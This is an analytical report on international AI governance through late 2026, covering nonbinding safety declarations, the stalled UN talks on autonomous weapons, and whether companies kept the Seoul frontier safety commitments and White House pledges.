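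The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, had asked governments for something harder, an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. At the end of November 2026 there was no such agreement, and no government had scheduled a negotiation that could produce one in the remaining month. The UN leaders' call came closest with its capability thresholds, but the leaders did not say what the thresholds were, and they proposed only that states meet when a system crosses one, not that they prohibit anything. LaForge and Orr now want middle powers to set red lines in time for the Geneva summit of June 2027. Guterres's framework is due towards the end of that year if governments adopt his timetable, but as described it contains no prohibitions.

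### What Washington and Beijing signed instead

The three governments whose signatures attracted most attention have the following record on the main declarations.

| Declaration | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | signed | signed | signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | refused | refused | signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | signed | signed | signed |
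| UN leaders' call, September 2026 | not at launch | not at launch | not at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | attended, did not sign | attended, not among the first six | did not sign |

It would be easy to conclude from the 2026 rows that Washington had gone off nonbinding declarations altogether. But on 15 November, six days after the Paris Call, the State Department announced one of its own. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that Britain, Japan, India and six other countries had joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.)

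The United States also sponsored a text against regulation. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios asked governments to sign the "Carolina Principles". According to The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation as tech leaders warn*, the countries that signed agreed not to write entirely new regulations for AI and to make rules only for "novel" situations. This is close to what Shaffer and Pollack described, where a powerful state uses soft law to hold back hard law it dislikes. Among these texts, it is the clearest case of a pledge meant to keep binding rules away, because Kratsios stated that aim publicly.

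Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the principles. He did not give them a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so either the principles do not affect existing law or China did not consider its signature very important.

China has mostly preferred arrangements that it leads or bilateral ones with the United States. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, argues that China has good reason to refuse a slowdown because its models are catching up and it can add electricity supply faster than the United States can. In September the two governments discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to VOA,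 the channel was not yet operating by mid-November.

### Why refuse something that costs nothing?

Governments may refuse to sign because even nonbinding declarations can burden them. The White House official who complained about bureaucracy had a point, since a joint testing group needs staff and would give other governments information about American companies. Domestic opponents can also quote a signed declaration when they ask for a law. A government that refuses for this reason expects nonbinding pledges to lead to binding rules, which supports those who defend pledges as a first step. This explanation fits the G7 group and the Paris Call reasonably well, but it fits the 2025 Paris statement poorly, because that statement set up no testing regime and would have been about as easy to ignore as the Bletchley Declaration. The obstacle there was more likely political, since Vance would have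 had to endorse international governance of AI in the same week that he attacked European regulation.

Another possible explanation is that signing safety declarations no longer did much for a government's reputation. This was plausible in 2025, when Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quoted a New York Times reporter's observation that people worried about AI catastrophe "have been sidelined" in favour of optimism and investment. But in September 2026, by Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. If reputation were what mattered to Washington, it should have returned to safety declarations then. Britain did move in that direction. After refusing to sign in 2025, it joined the Paris meeting in late 2026 and proposed its own compact. Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with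 six American companies a week after his UN speech, so he apparently saw some value in a safety pledge as long as no foreign government was party to it.

Domestic politics explains the American refusals best. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and rejecting international agreements appealed to the same voters. The United States also stayed out of the G20's Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, which had a section on AI, but partly for a reason unrelated to AI, its concerns about South Africa as host, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Domestic politics explains Britain's refusal less well, because Labour had won an election on a promise to regulate frontier developers and had no obvious voters to please by refusing. If politics was behind the British decision, the pressure probably came from Washington, but the only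 evidence for that here is the timing and the accusation from British companies.

So signing is easy only for a government that accepts both the wording and the other signatories. The charge of safety-washing, or pretending to support safety, does not fit the American government's record on international safety declarations very well, because the administration openly opposed both foreign safety declarations and new regulation. After its departure, the governments that signed in late 2026 included many already subject to the AI Act, and it is difficult to accuse them of signing to avoid binding rules. The companies that signed the Paris Call alongside those governments also gained whatever legitimacy it offers, but the American refusal does not show what they wanted from it.

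The withdrawals also provide a rough test of whether declarations crowd out law. If declarations relieve the pressure for law, a government that drops them should find it harder to avoid legislating. Congress passed no frontier AI statute in the 20 months between the revocation of Biden's order and the White House accord, and the administration spent part of that time trying to displace state laws. Britain produced no bill after its refusal either. This is weak evidence against the idea that declarations held legislation back, and the American case adds little to it, because the politics that led Trump to reject the declarations would also have impeded a federal law.

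## Autonomous weapons: nonbinding principles and a blocked treaty

The talks on autonomous weapons are a more direct test than the AI safety declarations of whether nonbinding rules crowd out binding ones, because governments had a specific choice between opening treaty negotiations and settling for nonbinding rules. On 21 November 2026, thirteen years after first putting the subject on the agenda, they postponed that choice for another two years.

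The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank would be autonomous in this sense, unlike one that a pilot steers by video. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that the people using such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when or where. Governments have no single accepted definition. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they provisionally agreed on a description only in November 2024, after ten years of annual meetings.

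### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the UN's 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty or stop the others from opening negotiations on one. At the 2021 review conference, Switzerland complained that some countries were abusing the rule to block changes, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

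A reasonable defence of the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate made the related argument that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out of it. His remarks are recorded in a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

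### Principles, a declaration and three summits

The convention's parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal meetings for three years and then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The first affirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. Others keep humans responsible for the weapons' use and recognise that new technology can help armed forces obey the law.

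In March 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) objected that nothing in the principles suggested a binding instrument as a possible goal, although most of the states present had called for one.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It covers military AI in general, so it is much broader than the weapons talks. The US State Department (2023) described it as "non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices" that built on existing Defense Department policy. More than 50 states later endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China did not.

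The United States presented the declaration in The Hague, at the first of a series of summits on responsible military AI. The second was in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries at the third summit, 35 endorsed its nonbinding text, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. The American refusal resembles the one in Paris a year earlier and suggests that US support for soft law on military AI did not extend to texts that other governments had drafted.

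### The calls for a treaty

About a week after the United States launched its declaration, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly asked states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The following month the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to a Future of Life Institute guide for diplomats (2024).

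The convention's parties responded with a weaker mandate. They told the expert group to draw up "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group was to meet for ten days a year, adopt its report by consensus and deliver it to the 2026 review conference. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) objected that the convention had committed itself to a low level of ambition for three years.

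The expert group finished on 4 September 2026. Its elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgement and control, and list measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Brazil said these included removing references to reliable and predictable weapons and to traceability, and weakening the language on prohibitions. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute blamed the United States and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

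By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention with a vote, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are a little over half of the 128 parties, which would be enough to start negotiations if the convention decided by majority vote.

### The argument that existing law is enough

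The American case against a treaty rests mainly on existing binding law. Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and take precautions before an attack. In a working paper, the United States (2019) called these rules a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons and added that states put them into practice through their own legal reviews and testing. On this view, a new treaty would mostly repeat existing law, and states would do better to explain how that law applies to new machines. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that it and several other states had proposed draft articles to do this.

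The second part of the case is national policy. The Defense Department has a directive on autonomy in weapons, and in a 2025 submission the United States called its policies on military AI the "gold standard". At the expert group's session in March 2026, several states wanted binding language requiring human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the American delegation again refused to accept thresholds that could constrain military operations.

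Critics accept that humanitarian law applies but deny that it is specific enough. The ICRC says the law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. A commander has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and it is hard to see how anyone can do that without knowing what the weapon will strike. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Austria objected that without common rules each state will interpret the law for itself.

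The critics have the stronger argument. General humanitarian law already applied to booby traps when states wrote specific rules for them, so existing legal coverage of a weapon doesn't make a treaty unnecessary. National policy is an even weaker substitute, since a government can rewrite its own directive without consulting other states. The American position is stronger on timing. If states disagree about what humanitarian law requires of an autonomous weapon, they may need several years of technical work before anyone can draft a good rule. But that work could just as well lead to a binding text, so the need for it is not a reason to make the result nonbinding.

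### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a nonbinding agreement. Israel also opposed binding rules.

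Reports differ on what Britain, France and Germany wanted. A Human Rights Watch campaigner, cited in a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, said the three proposed negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be binding. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian, lists them among the states that preferred a nonbinding deal. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. The campaigner's account fits best with what France said in September, when its delegate favoured a mandate to negotiate but offered to accept whatever could win consensus.

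Russia held up the first day of talks by refusing to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, spoke last. No other state supported the demand. The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The accord may be binding or optional, and the states must again agree on it by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view the outcome less favorably. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

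Diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. If so, American support for a treaty would probably not have been enough to open negotiations, because Russia could still have blocked them alone. We don't know whether the United States would have used its own veto if Russia had dropped its objections.

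Russia also shows that a government can oppose a treaty without offering a nonbinding alternative. It never endorsed or promoted the Political Declaration. In September its delegate said that humanitarian law already covered these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Apart from the praise for national policy, this is nearly the American argument, but Russia proposed no guidelines.

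### Did delegations use the nonbinding texts against a treaty?

The clearest case of a government setting a nonbinding text against a treaty dates from early 2023. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported that, days after the Costa Rica meeting, American officials called a ban premature and too narrow and said they preferred broad nonbinding practices for all military AI. In written answers to the same outlet, the State Department described the new declaration and then said that the United States "continues to believe" that it was too early to negotiate a treaty. That wording indicates that the opposition predated the declaration. The United States had already called existing law comprehensive in 2019 and said in 2021 that it preferred a nonbinding text. The declaration therefore cannot have caused the American position, though it may have made that position easier to present.

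Delegates also did not mention the Political Declaration in the main statements of September 2026, including the American and Russian ones. The American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions and voluntary exchanges about national practice, citing unresolved legal and technical questions.

Delegations made more use of the 2019 principles. In a 2020 debate on how to deal with the weapons' risks, the American statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (United States, 2020), cited the principle on using new technology to comply with the law to argue that states should pursue the technology's benefits as well as guard against its dangers. In its commentary on the principles, the United States (2020) treated the first one, that humanitarian law applies fully, as a reason to clarify that law further. Both times, the United States used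 the principles to move the discussion away from new prohibitions, though it did not claim that they made a treaty unnecessary.

India went further in September 2026. Its delegate wanted the expert group to keep deliberating, build on the eleven principles, and give states a place to discuss how they were applying the principles and the new elements at home. He also warned against creating parallel sets of rules. This position comes close to treating the nonbinding texts as the regime itself, although India did not rule out an eventual instrument.

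Supporters of a treaty used the same kind of text to push for binding rules. Austria argued that the elements agreed in September should now become the basis for negotiations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Nakamitsu called the experts' report "not the ceiling" but "the floor". This hardening argument has some force, because the elements give negotiators an agreed description of the weapons and a requirement of human control that they lacked in 2019. Nonbinding texts have also grown into treaties in other fields. But the need for consensus had already weakened these elements.

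The nonbinding texts played a fairly small part in the case against a treaty, which relied much more on existing humanitarian law. The better evidence that nonbinding work crowds out binding rules comes from the negotiating process. Under its 2023 mandate, the expert group spent three years on a text that bound nobody, and the American proposal would have occupied it for five more. Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as others did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, but each new mandate gives them a reason to wait. Some treaty supporters have accepted that reason. South Africa, for example, told the September meeting that it wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention.

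## The Seoul commitments and whether companies kept them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check than the government declarations because the sixteen original signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

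### What the companies promised

The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses. Under clause I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under clause II, they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose these thresholds and give examples. Companies should take input from their home governments and other trusted outsiders, but they set the thresholds themselves. According to the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company that publishes a framework on time but defines its thresholds too vaguely to measure has not done what it promised.

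In clause III, companies promise to explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. Clause IV contains the strongest promise. A company commits to continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, and "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguards can achieve this. The clause makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but it leaves the assessment to the company itself.

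Clauses V and VI commit companies to keep improving their methods and to assign staff and resources to the work. Under clause VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under clause VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models' risks and their adherence to the framework.

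Two provisions in the preamble also mattered later. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. They also affirm existing good practices, such as publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limits, but the text sets no date for these reports.

Some people at the launch treated the pledge as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The UK government's announcement quotes representatives of thirteen signatories, but only Hendrycks and IBM's privacy chief spoke in favour of regulation. The others praised the pledge without mentioning that a law might follow.

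### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and announced on 19 February that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the Midas tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. The grades combine whether a framework exists with how good it is, and the tracker's creator called them one opinionated take.

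METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a simpler record of which companies have published a safety framework. The latest full list, in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has twelve companies with a framework and six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. METR puts the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty signatories broke the promise, presumably because it counts IBM and Samsung as failures. An earlier version of METR's list had NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, so the total has improved slightly.

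The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. At the launch in 2024, Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI said his company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit, but Inflection's is among those missing from METR's list.

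These are the clearest breaches of the Seoul text. The best excuse is that the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could say it had no frontier model to assess. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral responded to its failing grade with a different argument, that the index penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the index, but the Seoul text does not exempt open models, and Meta published a framework while promoting its own open models.

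The charge of safety-washing fits Z.ai less well. The company broke a voluntary promise, but apparently not in order to escape binding rules. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance.

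### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework meets the deadline, but clauses II and IV also call for specific content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which of the twelve frameworks define dangerous levels of capability and which state conditions for halting deployment or development. The table shows those results alongside the same companies' overall scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

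| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | 33% |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | 24% |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | 18% |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | 18% |
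| xAI | yes | yes | no | 16% |
| NVIDIA | no | no | yes | 16% |
| Magic | yes | no | yes | 11% |
| Naver | no | yes | no | 10% |
| Cohere | no | no | no | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three elements. Companies that left out a capability threshold did not necessarily breach the commitments, because the Seoul text lets them define thresholds in other ways, such as estimates of risk. Omitting a halting condition is harder to excuse, since clause IV covers both development and deployment.

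The scores are very low, but Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, describe their benchmark as aspirational. They adapted its 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. They also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

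In the same assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. The Seoul text's standard is that an outsider should be able to tell whether a threshold has been breached, and even the leading companies fell short of it. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Companies did better at describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

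Later grades were little better. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index gave few grades above C, according to Fortune (2025). For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, and their grades for safety frameworks ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the companies with no framework, signing made no visible difference. Z.ai, which signed, received the same D- as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral, which signed, received the same F as DeepSeek, which did not. These grades are probably somewhat severe because, as Axios pointed out, the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and several of its graders share its concerns.

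Independent audits would be more informative than any of these gradings. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that reviewers first turn a framework's promises into specific controls, as auditors do in finance, because compliance with a vague promise depends largely on interpretation. G42 has promised annual external audits. When Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's framework, the company had promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

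### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments is against Google, which had published its framework on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris deadline, without a safety report. Some weeks later, it published a short model card (a summary of the model's abilities, limits and test results). The UK's AI Security Institute received access only after the release. In a letter that August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

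The passages relevant to Google's late report are clause VII and the good practice of publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. Neither sets a deadline or requires a report for each release, so Google did not clearly break them. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because people were using the model before anyone outside the company could read why Google thought it was safe. Google had labelled the March version experimental, but the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases.

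The complaint about the UK institute is weaker. Clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment, but the company can do this itself and need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text gives a special role to a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The lawmakers would have had a slightly better case under the separate Bletchley statement on safety testing, which Google DeepMind backed.

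The critics' best argument rests on Clause VIII, under which companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company may answer that nobody outside was involved, but it still has to answer. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had published no such explanation for that model. Google would have to argue that a general account of its practices is enough, or that a late explanation still counts, and the wording permits both readings.

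Google's statement was therefore defensible, largely because the text requires so little. xAI has a worse record on the same issue. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though its own framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI broke a specific promise, so the criticism doesn't depend on a strained reading of the text.

### How companies changed their own promises

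A company can also keep its framework but change its contents. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds. METR still credits xAI with having some thresholds, but the ones for cyberattacks did not limit the company, because it removed them soon after Grok 4 exceeded them.

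Other companies have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Google said in the framework it published just before the Paris summit that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause is narrower than Google's because OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta instead limits its security measures to what is "commercially practicable".

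Anthropic made the most significant change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. The version in force in 2025 described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on publishing Risk Reports and plans for safety work called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as current.

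The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic stops and three competitors carry on, they will still develop the dangerous capability, and the companies that reach it first will be the ones that cared least about safety. Anthropic could also lose the money and influence it needs to do safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

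This argument is reasonable for some risks and poor for others. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, withholding a similar one may protect few people. But if a company's own model might escape its control during testing, a competitor's recklessness doesn't reduce that danger, and a second uncontrolled system makes the situation worse. A condition based on the company's lead over its competitors would excuse the company from pausing in both cases.

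The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Each company can cite the others as a reason to continue, so they might all proceed even if each would prefer to stop.

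The change is also hard to reconcile with clause IV, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds the thresholds, whatever other companies are doing. Anthropic could reply that the preamble lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the preamble covers changes in how companies meet the commitments, and a company that proceeds above its threshold because it has no lead is not meeting clause IV. Such a company could avoid the contradiction only by redefining its thresholds to take account of what competitors have already released.

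Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. A company interested only in its reputation could have kept the old wording and quietly ignored it. But the pledge helped Anthropic's reputation for more than two years, and the company dropped it as its models approached the capability levels the pledge was written for. Both the old policy and the new one are consistent with sincere concern about safety. However, a company that says it can't stop alone has given a good reason for a law that would stop everyone, and it would need another explanation for opposing such a law.

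### What companies would have done without the pledge

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). OpenAI's representative in Seoul said that the commitments would promote practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". These three companies were mostly promising to do what they were already doing.

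The pledge probably led other companies to publish frameworks. By the end of 2025, nine of the seventeen signatories that had started without a framework had one. Meta published its framework in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline played a part. Some of the nine might have published anyway, to reassure customers or match competitors. But Naver and Cohere, which few people regarded as likely sources of catastrophic risk, seem unlikely to have written one then without the promise.

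A published framework restrains a company only if it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delay a release or pay for a safeguard. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026 companies built models that they judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Their frameworks may explain that caution, but so may fear of lawsuits or of criminals using the models to break into banks. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that staff wanted to release a model but waited because the framework required it.

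At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people whom the safety frameworks are supposed to restrain have a large say in whether those frameworks apply. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can decide without it, although the board may reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. The institute also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

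Even clear evidence of restraint would not necessarily show that the Seoul pledge worked. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul are also among the most likely to build a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. If Anthropic delayed a release under its policy, for example, the delay would be due mainly to a policy it adopted eight months before the summit. The pledge's effect has to come mostly from the nine later frameworks, of which Stelling and colleagues scored only Meta's and G42's above 20%. New laws are making that effect harder to isolate, because California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the EU expects one from developers of the most capable models.

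## Two White House pledges, 2023 and 2026

The Biden administration presented its 2023 pledge with AI companies as temporary, until binding rules replaced it. President Trump signed a second pledge in 2026 while opposing such rules. Five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) signed both, so comparing the two gives some idea of whether a government's stated plan to legislate makes a difference.

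### The eight commitments of July 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
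- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
- publish a report on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
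- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises required much more of the companies than others. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but the promise to work on cancer detection covered work that most AI companies would have done anyway. The July commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and its rivals were exempt.

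The administration that negotiated the pledge made the first-step defence of soft law in advance, presenting voluntary commitments as a step toward binding rules. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When the second group signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledge "an important bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was in preparation.

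### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the 2023 pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

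The average score was 53%. (The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, but the body of both versions gives 53.3%.) OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its body. The lower figure is probably right. Each company could earn three points, and the top scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned two each. The other two companies that scored above zero must have earned one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

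A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment, on reports, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Several signatories also develop few models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple's score is therefore only weak evidence that it ignored the pledge, though it strongly suggests that outsiders could not tell whether it had.

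High scores need similar caution. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undermined that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child abuse.

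The study cannot show what the pledge caused, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. One of the automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models.

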